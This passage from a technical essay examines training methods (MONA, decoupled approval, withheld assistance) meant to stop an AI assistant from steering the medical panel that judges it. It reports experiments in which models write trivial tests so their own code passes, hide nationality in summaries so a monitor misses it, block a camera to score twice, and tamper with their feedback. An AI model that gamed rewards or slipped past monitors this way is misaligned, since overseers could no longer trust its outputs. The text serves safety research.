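Ordinary training favours the slanted brief even though the approver marked it down, because the gain of 0.3 at the vote outweighs the loss of 0.1 in approval. The developer could correct this by weighting approval more than three times as heavily as the vote, but nobody knows the right multiple in advance. MONA favours the fair brief without this tuning.

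This depends on the approver rating the fair brief higher. If the slanted brief looks fair and earns 0.85, MONA reinforces it too. This could easily happen, since a brief that leaves out the contrary trials is shorter and clearer, and approvers like clear briefs. If both briefs earn 0.8, approval doesn't push the model either way, and it writes whichever one it was already inclined to write. The training doesn't optimise for the slant that wins the most votes in either case, but the slants that remain are the ones the approver can't detect.

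### What the model has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues make the argument precise with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A model has a control incentive on some quantity if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that quantity, to a reward that counts towards the action's score. (The term describes the diagram. It doesn't imply that the model wants anything.)

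Let $s_i$ be the state that action $a_i$ leads to. Under Theorem 3.1, a model in ordinary training has a control incentive on every state $s_i, \dots, s_T$ and every reward $r_i, \dots, r_T$. A model trained with MONA has this incentive on $s_i$, $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$, but not on any later state or reward.

The proof is short. In ordinary training, every later reward $r_j$ counts towards the score of $a_i$, and the diagram contains the chain

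$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \dots \to s_j \to r_j.$$

Every state and reward on that chain therefore meets the definition. With MONA, only $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$ count towards $a_i$, and both depend directly on $s_i$. The arrows still continue from $s_i$ to $s_{i+1}$ and beyond, but they never reach a reward that counts.

For the brief, this removes the model's incentive to influence what the specialists believe when they vote, but not its incentive to influence the approver.

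The result holds only if the diagram is right to show no arrow from later states to approval. Such an arrow appears if approvers learn the verdict before they rate the brief. It also appears if they learn over many rounds which briefs won and start to prefer similar ones. A developer should therefore not tell approvers how the votes went.

The theorem also concerns incentives at each step, not what a trained network will do. Because the same weights write the brief and the answer, a tendency that the verdicts reinforce in answers can spread to briefs, as it can with masking. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe two other ways the method could fail. Each step of a multi-step hack might happen to look best to humans. Or a model might reason about its own future steps and choose an action that commits it to a course, even though training doesn't reward it for doing so.

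### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three experiments. The two methods used the same rewards at each step and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

| Experiment | Model and runs | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing tests, then code | Gemini 1.5 Flash, 10 seeds | Trivial tests and code that passes only those | Varied tests and working code |
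| Summarising a loan application, then deciding | Gemini 1.5 Flash, 5 seeds | Decisions depend on forbidden information | Decisions don't depend on it |
| Pushing a box past a camera | Exact calculation, plus a small neural network averaged over 10 runs | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Scores once, as intended |

The coding experiment is closest to the medical panel, because the model helped create the standard for its own work. In the first step, it wrote ten tests for a programming problem, and a frozen copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash scored them for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. In the second, it wrote a program and earned reward for the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer so that training could improve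 it.

After about 500 training updates, the model in ordinary training was exploiting the setup by writing trivial tests for its own programs. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, each with a list already in order, and a program that returned its input unchanged. Later it wrote programs that returned a constant. It earned high reward, but its programs did badly on separate tests not used in training. The model trained with MONA earned less reward, but its programs did better on those separate tests. It had also tried trivial tests, but training didn't reinforce them.

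In an interview, Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, one of the researchers, why MONA should prevent this. A trivial test is correct, so an approver who checks only correctness would give it full marks. Lindner replied that the AI rater, though told to check correctness, probably also preferred more thorough tests, and that this was probably the main reason for the result. The team hadn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone. He considers the rater a reasonable stand-in for a person who can't fully judge the tests but finds ten identical ones odd.

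That is a fair defence, since ordinary training used the same rater and still produced the hack. But it also means the experiment corresponds to the case where the fair brief earns 0.8 and the slanted one 0.7. It doesn't show what happens when the approver can't tell them apart.

The model also found a single-step hack, writing a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected output. The length penalty suppressed this hack, but MONA itself does not prevent it. A medical model could similarly tailor its answer to whatever the brief emphasises.

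In the loan experiment, the model summarised an invented application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A frozen monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4.

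With ordinary training, the model exceeded that level and received almost no penalties. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, so its decisions depended on nationality. The summaries had come to encode nationality in a form that the monitor didn't detect. With MONA, the model scored close to 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

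In one run of this experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward and so rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The results were much the same, so the monitor evidently contributed little. This suggests that MONA succeeded here because it cut the link between the decision and the summary, not because the approval was good.

The camera experiment uses a 4 by 4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The model gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per move. The episode ends once the camera registers a box in the hole. The intended behaviour is to push in one box, but a model that first blocks the camera with a box can push in both. Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval from how well each move served the intended behaviour, then added noise to imitate a worse approver.

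They also varied how many future steps the training took into account. With one step, the model didn't block the camera. Longer horizons made it better at the task but more likely to cheat, and with noisier approval it needed a longer horizon to do the task well. With no approval, it cheated less than with very noisy approval but needed a longer horizon to do anything useful. In another test, they started from a network that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA stopped it from doing so.

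A fourth experiment was inconclusive. Two models bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at low prices. The models tried this but never settled into it, so the experiment could not test whether MONA would prevent it.

### An independent follow-up

There is little independent evidence. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used the original team's released result files to confirm the published figures for the camera experiment. The network cheated in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7% with ordinary training, compared with 0.0% and 99.9% with MONA. Heath did not rerun the full training.

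Heath also replaced the calculated approval with approval from simple classifiers trained on examples. In the best run, the model never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. As Heath points out, a model that fails at nearly everything has no opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety.

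The classifiers also had an advantage that a real approver would lack. One estimated the probability that a move belonged to the intended behaviour, the other estimated the probability that it belonged to the hack, and the approval was the first minus the second. This required somebody to know what the hack looked like. MONA is meant for cases where nobody does, so this experiment does not test its most important use.

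### When approval comes from a frozen model

Because it is hard to forecast what an action will lead to, a developer may be tempted to find out by observation instead. One way is to let a frozen model finish the task from that point and use the result as approval. The trained model can't coordinate with its own future steps, because the frozen model takes all the later steps.

Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loans. A frozen model read each summary and made the decision, and the reward for that decision served as the approval for the summary. Multi-step hacking returned because the trained model learned to exploit the frozen model's weaknesses, as happens with a frozen assistant. It wrote summaries that led the frozen model to use nationality without any mention of it.

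A medical developer could easily make the same mistake with the reward model that has learned to predict the panel's verdicts. It seems a natural approver because it is fast and takes little compute. If it scores a brief by the verdict likely to follow, the slanted brief earns 0.9 and the fair one 0.6, and approval then contains the quantity that MONA was supposed to remove.

Farquhar and colleagues rank possible approvers from safest to least safe, by how much approval depends on outcomes. Here is their ranking applied to the medical brief.

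| How the approver rates a brief | How a slanted brief could still earn approval |
|---|---|
| Judges whether it would help them to finish the case themselves | They overlook the slant (but they also reject good briefs that they wouldn't know how to use) |
| Predicts how useful it will be, without seeing what the model does next | They overlook the slant |
| Relies on a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor foresees a favourable verdict and doesn't mention that the slant causes it |
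| Finishes the case with the brief and scores the result | The slant influences their own decision |
| Lets the trained model finish the case in a simulation | The slant works in the simulation |
| Waits for the real verdict | The slant works on the panel, as in ordinary training |

The researchers expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases, and their main experiments used that kind of approval. It is less restrictive than the first because people can often recognise a good plan that they couldn't have made themselves. The researchers leave testing the whole range in a realistic setting to later work.

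### Scoring an action that the model did not take

Even a one-step reward can go wrong if the action affects the rating. Suppose the approver also sits on the panel and has read the brief that the specialists are using. A flattering brief might make the approver more generous, so that the next score is too high regardless of what is being scored. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. The model draws two actions independently from the same probabilities. It carries out one of them, *a*, and the approver scores the other, the query *k*. Training then updates the model on the query alone.

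Let *δ(k)* be the score that the approver would give the query without any interference, and let *c(a)* be the amount that the action taken adds to whatever score comes next. The corruption *c* is additive and query-independent, meaning that it shifts all scores equally. Write $\pi_\theta(k)$ for the probability that the model chooses *k*. Because *a* and *k* are independent, the expected update splits into

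$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(k)+c(a))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c(a)]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k)\big].$$

The last factor is zero, since probabilities always add up to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k)\big] = \sum_k \pi_\theta(k)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(k)}{\pi_\theta(k)} = \nabla_\theta\sum_k\pi_\theta(k) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

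The corruption therefore cancels on average, although it still adds noise to individual updates.

Suppose the model writes fair and slanted briefs equally often, with true approval of 0.8 and 0.7, and that a slanted brief in use adds 0.5 to the next score. If the approver scores the brief in use, the fair one gets 0.8 and the slanted one 1.2, so training reinforces slanted briefs. If the scored brief comes from an independent query instead, either kind has an even chance of receiving the bonus. The fair brief then averages 1.05 and the slanted one 0.95, so the fair brief still scores 0.1 higher.

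Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where the model collected apples. A pair of movable blocks stored the feedback, so the model could change its own score by pushing them.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| One-step approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
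| One-step approval of an independent query | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the model can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The figures average two seeds, and the approval rows use the policy-gradient version of the method. Most of the improvement came with the change to one-step approval, and decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. The approval came from a network that had learned from the true rewards, so the experiment provides little evidence about fallible human approvers. The detector caught all tampering by a model it hadn't helped to train, but the model trained against it learned to tamper unnoticed in 46% of episodes.

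### Why persuasion breaks the proof

The cancellation works only if the corruption raises all scores equally, an assumption Uesato and colleagues consider too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the score specifically for queries about the same action. Persuasion often works this way. A slanted brief convinces the approver that certain trials don't matter, so they go easier on the next brief that leaves those trials out, rather than on all briefs.

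Suppose having read a slanted brief adds 0.4 to the score of a slanted query and nothing to the score of a fair one. If the model slants a share *p* of its briefs, a slanted query scores 0.7 + 0.4*p* on average and a fair one still scores 0.8. The slanted query therefore has the higher average when *p* exceeds 0.25. Below that share, training makes slanting rarer, but above it each round makes slanting more common and so increases its advantage. Uesato and colleagues similarly suspect that their guarantees might survive if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough. Before training starts, a developer should check how often the model slants its briefs.

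A more basic difficulty is that the approver has to read the query to score it, so a persuasive query can influence its own score even if the approver has read nothing else. Decoupling helps against altered records and the lasting influence of earlier briefs, but choosing the query independently can't stop that query from persuading the approver.

### What the method gives up

A model trained with MONA can't learn from successes that the approver fails to foresee. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with Move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An approver would have marked it down, so MONA would have had difficulty producing it. In medicine, an unusual way of ordering the evidence might make specialists more accurate for reasons that nobody has worked out. Training on the results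 of settled cases could lead a model to this ordering, but training on approval probably wouldn't.

The loss is only partial. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the future reward an expert could expect after each action, a perfectly trained model earns at least as much reward as the expert. People can also approve of a plan they would never have thought of, as long as somebody can explain it to them.

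The researchers nevertheless advised against using MONA for the systems of 2025, calling it "probably unnecessary". They thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking, and they recommended better monitoring first. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare disguised failures and don't trust the monitor to catch them all. A medical panel arguably comes close to meeting those conditions. It would also lose less than most users by adopting MONA, because the outcome MONA ignores is the panel's verdict, which is an unreliable guide to the right answer on hard cases.

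### Who assists the approver

Like the panel before, the approver has to read something persuasive and judge it. Richard Ngo raised this objection to myopic training in 2020, and Filan put it to Lindner in the interview. Suppose an AI is writing a book and a person approves each paragraph by imagining how the book will continue. If the person imagines a bestseller and doesn't realise that it would be propaganda, the approval rewards the first step towards the propaganda, and the model has hacked the imagined outcome instead of the real one.

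Lindner argued earlier in the conversation that a hack would have to look at least as good to the approver as an honest plan, and that the first steps of hacks usually look odd. This is plausible for ten identical tests but less so for a medical brief, where the first step is to leave something out, which gives the approver nothing odd to see.

Specialists who need a brief to judge an answer may well need help judging the brief too. Farquhar and colleagues allow the model to explain its action before the approver rates it, but they warn that this makes single-step hacking more likely. With a stronger predictor, the approver has to worry about the predictor's incentives. In the loan example, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality, correctly forecast a high reward, and have no reason to tell anyone why.

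A commenter on the blog post suggests having copies of the model debate each step in front of a human rater, who should mark down steps they don't understand even if those steps are correct. The commenter acknowledges that the copies might collude. If any such helper shares weights with the model in training, that model again influences its own training signal, one stage earlier. The approver's assistant therefore needs the same precautions as the panel's assistant, such as separate training and fixed weights during a round.

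The approver has an easier task than the panel, because checking whether a brief is complete is simpler than choosing a treatment. When the brief comes first, the approver also rates it before the model has recommended anything, so the approver can't knowingly favour the model's answer. Most evaluations put the answer first, which removes this protection and again lets an answer win by being easy to summarise favourably.

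A developer can test an approver by taking 200 briefs that independent experts consider complete and removing one important contrary trial from a copy of each. The approver then rates both versions of each brief, without seeing them side by side or knowing which is which. If the complete version gets the higher rating in 160 pairs, approval favours completeness 80% of the time, with a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. If it does so in only 100 pairs, MONA gives the model no reason to include the trial. The test is easier than the real task, because the model may learn during training to make omissions that are harder to notice than an experimenter's. The developer should therefore repeat the test with briefs from later rounds.

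Even with a good approver, the panel reads the brief before it votes on the answer, and that vote trains the model. Approval stops the vote from reinforcing slanted briefs, but any existing slant still affects which answers win unless the developer rewards answers only on cases that the panel judged without a brief.

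## Withholding assistance from randomly chosen cases

To keep a slanted brief from determining which answers win, a developer can have the panel judge some randomly chosen cases without the assistant. The developer can then base all the reward on the verdicts in these cases, or keep training on every verdict and use these cases to measure how far the assistant moves the panel.

### Rewarding only the withheld cases

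The developer withholds the brief in a share *q* of cases. If *q* is 10%, the panel judges 200 of the 2,000 cases in a round unaided and reads briefs on the other 1,800. The training rule gives reward only for the 200 unaided cases and multiplies each reward by 1/*q*, which is 10 here.

Let *W* be 1 if the developer withholds the brief and 0 otherwise. Let *v* be 1 if the panel prefers the trained model's answer *y* and 0 if it prefers the rival's, and write $V_0(y)$ for the probability that it prefers *y* without a brief. The reward is *Wv/q*. For a given answer and brief, its average is

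$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{Wv}{q}\;\Big|\;y,a\right] = q\cdot\frac{V_0(y)}{q} + (1-q)\cdot 0 = V_0(y).$$

The reward is therefore an unbiased estimate of the approval that the answer would get from an unaided panel. Statisticians call this division by *q* inverse-probability weighting. It only rescales the updates if the developer withholds every type of case equally often, but it matters when the rates differ. Without the weights, a developer who withholds half of the easy cases and a tenth of the hard ones would give the easy cases five times too much influence relative to the hard ones.

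The average doesn't depend on the brief, so the assistance term vanishes from the training update. Since *q* now stands for the withholding rate, write $b_\theta(a \mid y)$ for the probability that the model writes the brief *a*. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{Wv}{q}\,\nabla_\theta \log b_\theta(a\mid y)\right] = \mathbb{E}\Big[V_0(y)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a b_\theta(a\mid y)\Big] = 0,$$

because the probabilities of all possible briefs add up to 1, the same fact that makes decoupled approval work. This holds even if one set of weights writes both the answers and the briefs. Unlike masking, the rule also stops briefs that drift in the model's favour from winning it more reward, because no verdict that counts comes with a brief.

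The derivation assumes that the developer draws the cases at random, independently of the model's answer and the brief. If the model could tell in advance which cases would get no assistance, training would shape its answers only on those cases.

### The cost in noise

Training usually subtracts a typical reward *m* from each verdict, so that above-average answers become more probable and below-average ones less so. If *m* equals $V_0$, the variance of the weighted reward is

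$$\operatorname{Var}\left[\frac{W(v-m)}{q}\right] = \frac{V_0(1-V_0)}{q}.$$

If an unaided panel prefers the trained model 60% of the time, this is 0.24 when the developer withholds every brief and 2.4 when the developer withholds one in ten. A round of 2,000 cases with one brief in ten withheld therefore provides about as much information for training as a round of 200 with every brief withheld.

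If the software mistakenly records a reward of 0 for each assisted case instead of skipping it, the training algorithm treats the 0 as a below-average result and penalises the answer just because its case came with a brief. These penalties cancel out on average, but they raise the variance from 2.4 to 5.64.

The developer can recover some of the lost information by replacing the constant *m* with a prediction *m(y)* from a reward model. The reward becomes *m(y)* + *W*(*v* − *m(y)*)/*q*, which still averages $V_0(y)$ however bad the predictions are, as long as they don't depend on the draw. Its variance is

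$$\operatorname{Var}(v) + \frac{1-q}{q}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(v-m(y))^2\big].$$

If the predictions reduce the average squared error from 0.24 to 0.12, the variance at a 10% withholding rate falls from 2.4 to 1.32. The developer can even fit the reward model to assisted verdicts, because the unassisted verdicts correct its bias.

### Counterfactual oversight and oracles

This rule comes from two closely related earlier proposals. In Paul Christiano's counterfactual oversight, a person gives feedback on a small random share of a system's decisions, and the system treats every decision as one the person might check. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) developed a similar idea for oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions.

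An oracle's answer can change the outcome it predicts. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that an oracle rewarded for answers that come true may word them as self-fulfilling prophecies. To prevent this, Armstrong and O'Rourke propose occasionally hiding the answer, which they call an erasure. An automated system then waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If no erasure occurs, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down before anybody reads its answer.

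Suppose the oracle predicts a quantity *F* with the answer *o*, and its reward after an erasure *E* is the negative squared error. Its expected reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-(F-o)^2 \mid E\big] = -\operatorname{Var}(F\mid E) - \big(\mathbb{E}[F\mid E]-o\big)^2.$$

Nobody reads the answer after an erasure, so *o* can't influence *F*. The oracle gets the most reward by answering $\mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$, so it predicts what would happen if its prediction stayed secret.

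Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) connected the two proposals. An erasure means that the developer has selected the current case for training. The label for that case has to come from a process that the oracle hasn't influenced, although the people who produce the label may see the question. The withheld cases meet this condition if the specialists judge them without the brief or any substitute for it.

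Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. The first oracle might then predict the world in which people read the second one's answer. A medical panel would make the same mistake by letting specialists consult another chatbot when the brief doesn't appear. If that chatbot descends from the trained model, the model again influences the verdicts that train it.

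The proposal also relies on a grading system that the oracle can't manipulate. Wei Dai initially argued that a simple comparison with an independent label would be safe, but began to doubt this after a commenter objected that the grader is a physical system open to tampering. Withholding briefs doesn't protect the recorded verdicts either.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model that the oracle uses for planning, so people can read every real answer. For a medical panel, this would mean predicting the unassisted verdict instead of collecting it, but the developer would still need some real ones to check the predictions.

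### Training for an unaided panel

Under the training rule, the target is the unassisted verdict, so the training signal loses the 12 points of accuracy that the assistant adds. Training also rewards the model for exploiting the mistakes that unassisted specialists make. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, for example, the trained models misled people who had no AI assistant.

Armstrong and O'Rourke show a similar drawback in a small experiment. They trained a neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, using only predictions that nobody read. When people did read a prediction, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on those that people read, because it had learned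 what companies earn when nobody reads the prediction.

If the developer collects verdicts only for training, randomly withholding briefs makes little sense, because withholding all of them would give the same target with a tenth of the variance. Random withholding is useful when assisted verdicts have another purpose, such as advising the doctors who treat these patients. Those doctors then get the better verdicts on 1,800 cases, while the other 200 train the model.

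Most developers who pay for an assistant will want the training signal to benefit from its accuracy. They can train on all the verdicts and use the cases judged without the assistant for measurement.

### Measuring how far the assistant moves the panel

Suppose the panel sides with the trained model in 66% of assisted cases and 60% of withheld ones. Random assignment makes the two groups of cases alike on average, so the difference of 6 percentage points estimates the effect of the briefs. With *n* cases in total, its standard error is

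$$\sqrt{\frac{0.66\times 0.34}{(1-q)\,n} + \frac{0.60\times 0.40}{q\,n}}.$$

The table applies this to 2,000 cases. The last column compares each rate with a round in which the panel always has a brief.

| Withholding rate | Standard error | 95% interval for the shift | Panel accuracy | Right verdicts lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0 points | −3.8 to 15.8 | 81.4% | 12 |
| 10% | 3.6 points | −1.1 to 13.1 | 80.8% | 24 |
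| 20% | 2.7 points | 0.7 to 11.3 | 79.6% | 48 |
| 50% | 2.2 points | 1.8 to 10.2 | 76.0% | 120 |

Withholding assistance from 10% of cases in a single round isn't enough to distinguish a shift of 6 points from no shift. Withholding it from 50% is enough, but the panel loses half of what the assistant adds. Three rounds at 10% give a standard error of 2.1 points and lose 72 correct verdicts, whereas one round at 50% loses 120. Using three rounds works only if the shift stays about the same throughout, which is doubtful if the assistant or the specialists are changing. A developer could therefore withhold assistance from 50% of cases in the first round after a refresh and from 10% afterwards. Having specialists judge the same case with and without assistance can also reduce the number of cases needed.

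### Why a shift alone doesn't prove steering

If the trained model usually has the better answer and unaided specialists often miss it, a good assistant will increase the model's share of favourable verdicts. The same 66%, 60%, 82% and 70% fit two very different situations, shown here per 2,000 cases.

| | Model has the better answer in 1,400 cases | Model has the better answer in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
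| Unassisted errors in the model's favour | 200 | 400 |
| Unassisted errors against the model | 400 | 200 |
| Assisted errors in the model's favour | 140 | 340 |
| Assisted errors against the model | 220 | 20 |

In the left column, the briefs correct mistakes in both directions and bring the model's share of verdicts closer to the 70% it deserves. In the right column, they correct 180 of the 200 mistakes that hurt the model but only 60 of the 400 that help it, so its share rises from 60% to 66% when it deserves 50%. Briefs that criticise rival answers more thoroughly than the trained model's would have this effect. The developer needs settled cases to find out which column applies.

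Steering could still occur even if briefs don't change how often the panel sides with the model. For example, briefs might correct 100 errors that favoured the model and introduce 100 others that also favour it. Training would then reinforce whatever the new errors have in common.

### Risk scores in a Wisconsin court

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a randomized trial that compared assisted and unassisted court decisions. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to demand cash bail or accept a signature bond, which requires no deposit. In a random half of the cases, the judge also received a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment. This simple scoring system uses a person's age and criminal history to estimate the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime.

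The interim data cover 1,891 first arrests. The judge's decision matched the system's recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge had not seen it and 75.5% when the judge had, a difference of 5.6 points with a standard error of 2.0. The recommendation therefore influenced decisions, but Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of wrong ones. Decisions based on the scores alone would have been worse than the judge's on some outcomes, mostly because the system recommended cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble if released.

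They could compare error rates even though some of the evidence is missing because of the judge's choice. If the judge demands cash bail, nobody finds out how that person would have behaved on a signature bond. But random assignment puts about the same share of people who would cause no trouble into both groups. If the recommendations lead to 30 more signature bonds for such people per 1,000 cases, they must also lead to 30 fewer unnecessary demands for bail. This makes it possible to measure the difference between the groups' error rates without knowing either rate. A medical developer could use the same reasoning when a panel chooses between surgery and waiting, and only waiting reveals whether the patient needed surgery.

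The result is a reason for caution about treating agreement with an assistant as a sign of its quality. It is provisional, because Ben-Michael and colleagues present the interim analysis as an illustration of their method. They also assume that seeing a recommendation in one case doesn't affect the judge's decision in another. They analysed only first arrests to make this assumption more plausible, but a judge can still learn from recommendations about other people.

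### What earlier briefs leave behind

Specialists may also carry a bias from earlier briefs into the cases where the brief is withheld. In 2023, Vicente and Matute had people classify images in a simulated medical task, with or without help from a biased AI. Those who had its help tended to repeat its mistakes, and they kept making the same kind of mistake after the help ended. The effect may be weaker on a medical panel, because the task was artificial and the participants were not experienced specialists.

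Carry-over can also include lost skill. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors at Polish clinics performed without AI before and after the clinics introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from about 28% to about 22%. The study was observational, and critics pointed out that differences between the patients or a heavier workload in the later period could explain some or all of the fall.

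These two kinds of carry-over distort the comparison in different ways. A specialist who has lost skill makes more mistakes on withheld cases, so the assistant looks more valuable than it was when the panel began. A specialist who has picked up the assistant's bias toward the trained model favors that model on withheld cases too. The gap between assisted and withheld verdicts then shrinks as the influence spreads, and a developer who watches only the gap might conclude the problem is going away.

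Carry-over also weakens the training rule. A brief in an assisted case earns no reward from that case, but it can change how the specialists judge a withheld case a week later. Ordinary training doesn't credit the brief with that later verdict. But a developer who trains several versions of a model over many rounds and keeps the one with the highest approval would select for such effects. A commenter on Wei Dai's post raises this concern about population-based training, which selects among whole models in roughly this way. Christiano replies elsewhere in the discussion that most common learning algorithms optimise reward only within an episode, which here would be a single case.

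### Four effects of repeated exposure

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) separates the influence of the current brief from that of earlier ones. It defines four effects by comparing what the same judges would do after different histories. $Y_t(1,\dots,1,0)$ is the average result in case *t* if the judges had help in every earlier case but not in this one, and the notation for other histories follows the same pattern.

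The result can be any outcome, such as whether a decision is right. This example uses the share of specialists' votes that favour the trained model. Suppose that share is 56% for specialists who have never seen a brief, 62% for those seeing their first, 66% for those who have had one in every case, and 60% for those who have just lost access.

| Effect | Comparison | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global | $Y_t(1,\dots,1,1) - Y_t(0,\dots,0,0)$ | 66 − 56 = 10 points |
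| Immediate | $Y_t(0,\dots,0,1) - Y_t(0,\dots,0,0)$ | 62 − 56 = 6 points |
| Habituation | $Y_t(1,\dots,1,1) - Y_t(0,\dots,0,1)$ | 66 − 62 = 4 points |
| Skilling | $Y_t(1,\dots,1,0) - Y_t(0,\dots,0,0)$ | 60 − 56 = 4 points |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. The skilling effect is named for outcomes such as accuracy, where a negative value means that judges have lost skill. Here it measures how much judges still lean towards the trained model without the brief.

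Separating the effects helps a developer decide what to change. If briefs raise accuracy at first but the gain fades with use, specialists may have started to trust the assistant too much or to ignore it. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviews to find out which. If briefs lower accuracy at first but help later, specialists may need practice before the developer counts their verdicts.

### The bias in case-by-case randomization

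When a developer randomizes each case separately, every specialist has a mixed history. The comparison then measures neither the global nor the immediate effect. Suppose carry-over is proportional to the share of earlier cases that came with a brief, which is 1 − *q* on average. With habituation effect Δ and skilling effect λ, the measured shift differs from the global effect by

$$-\big[q\,\Delta + (1-q)\,\lambda\big].$$

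In the example, both effects are 4 points, so the developer measures 6 points instead of 10 at any withholding rate. At a rate of 10%, the panel would side with the model in 65.6% of assisted cases and 59.6% of withheld ones, close to the 66% and 60% above. Withholding less often reduces the part of the error due to habituation but increases the part due to skilling. The only way to remove both parts is to use judges with different histories.

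Wang and Baiocchi calculate the bias for three simple patterns of behaviour, assuming no skilling effect. In the first, automation bias, judges follow the assistant more often as they get used to it. If the assistant is right with probability μ and full exposure raises the chance of following it by β, the bias in a long trial is −*q*(2μ − 1)β. For μ = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the trial understates the global effect on accuracy by 6 percentage points when *q* = 0.5 and by 1.2 when *q* = 0.1.

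In their other two patterns, the trial overstates the assistant's benefit if judges grow tired of wrong alerts and start to ignore a generally reliable assistant, and understates it if they gradually learn when to trust the assistant.

Few experiments address this. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance published between January 2023 and June 2026, more than half of them medical. Only 51, or 18.6%, assessed whether the effect changed with repeated exposure or lasted after the assistance ended. The issue could have arisen in all 274, because the review included only trials in which some judges had assistance more than once. The exact count may be off, because this was a rapid review in which an AI tool did the searching and screening and one person corrected the extracted data.

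### Staggering when help starts and stops

Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design to estimate all four effects, which randomizes judges instead of cases. Some judges always have the assistant, some never do, and the others either gain or lose access at a randomly assigned time.

At any point in the trial, the developer can then compare judges with the four histories in the table. For example, comparing judges who have just lost access with those who have never had it gives the skilling effect. The estimates are unbiased if the assignments are random, the assistant stays fixed during the trial, and one judge's assistance doesn't affect another judge's decisions. Their framework formally covers only assistants that recommend a single decision, but they note that the same ideas apply to free-text briefs.

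The design needs many judges. With *T* time periods it has 2*T* schedules, so four periods require at least eight judges, with only one on each schedule. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of automation bias, the design needed more than about 175 judges to estimate the global effect more accurately than case-by-case randomization when β was 0.2, and more than about 3,678 when β was 0.05. With fewer judges, the extra noise outweighed the reduction in bias. Such a trial is feasible for a company with hundreds of raters but not for a panel of nine specialists.

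A developer with a small panel can still compare it with a few outsiders. Suppose the developer recruits three more specialists who never see a brief and asks them to vote on the 200 withheld cases. If the nine regular specialists side with the trained model more often on those cases, the cause may be carry-over or ordinary differences between people. If individual specialists' rates vary with a standard deviation of 8 points, the comparison has a standard error of 5.3 points however many cases they judge. Having all twelve vote on the same set of cases before anyone sees a brief helps, because the developer can then compare how much each group has changed, which removes any differences that were there from the start.

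### Running the scheme

For the medical panel, a developer could organise a round as follows.

1. Before the first round with an assistant, have the nine specialists and the three outsiders judge a common set of cases without help, including settled cases.
2. Choose the withholding rate and write down the analysis before the round starts.
3. Have the trained model write every answer and the assistant write every brief, including briefs for cases that the developer may withhold.
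4. Only then draw the withheld cases at random. Keep the list sealed from the model, the assistant and the specialists until each case opens.
5. In withheld cases, log the brief without showing it, and bar the specialists from using any other AI.
6. Record individual votes before the specialists discuss a case, and keep the outsiders away from both the briefs and the discussions.
7. Compare the cases by the group the draw put them in, even if a specialist saw a withheld brief by mistake. Otherwise, the developer could discard inconvenient cases.

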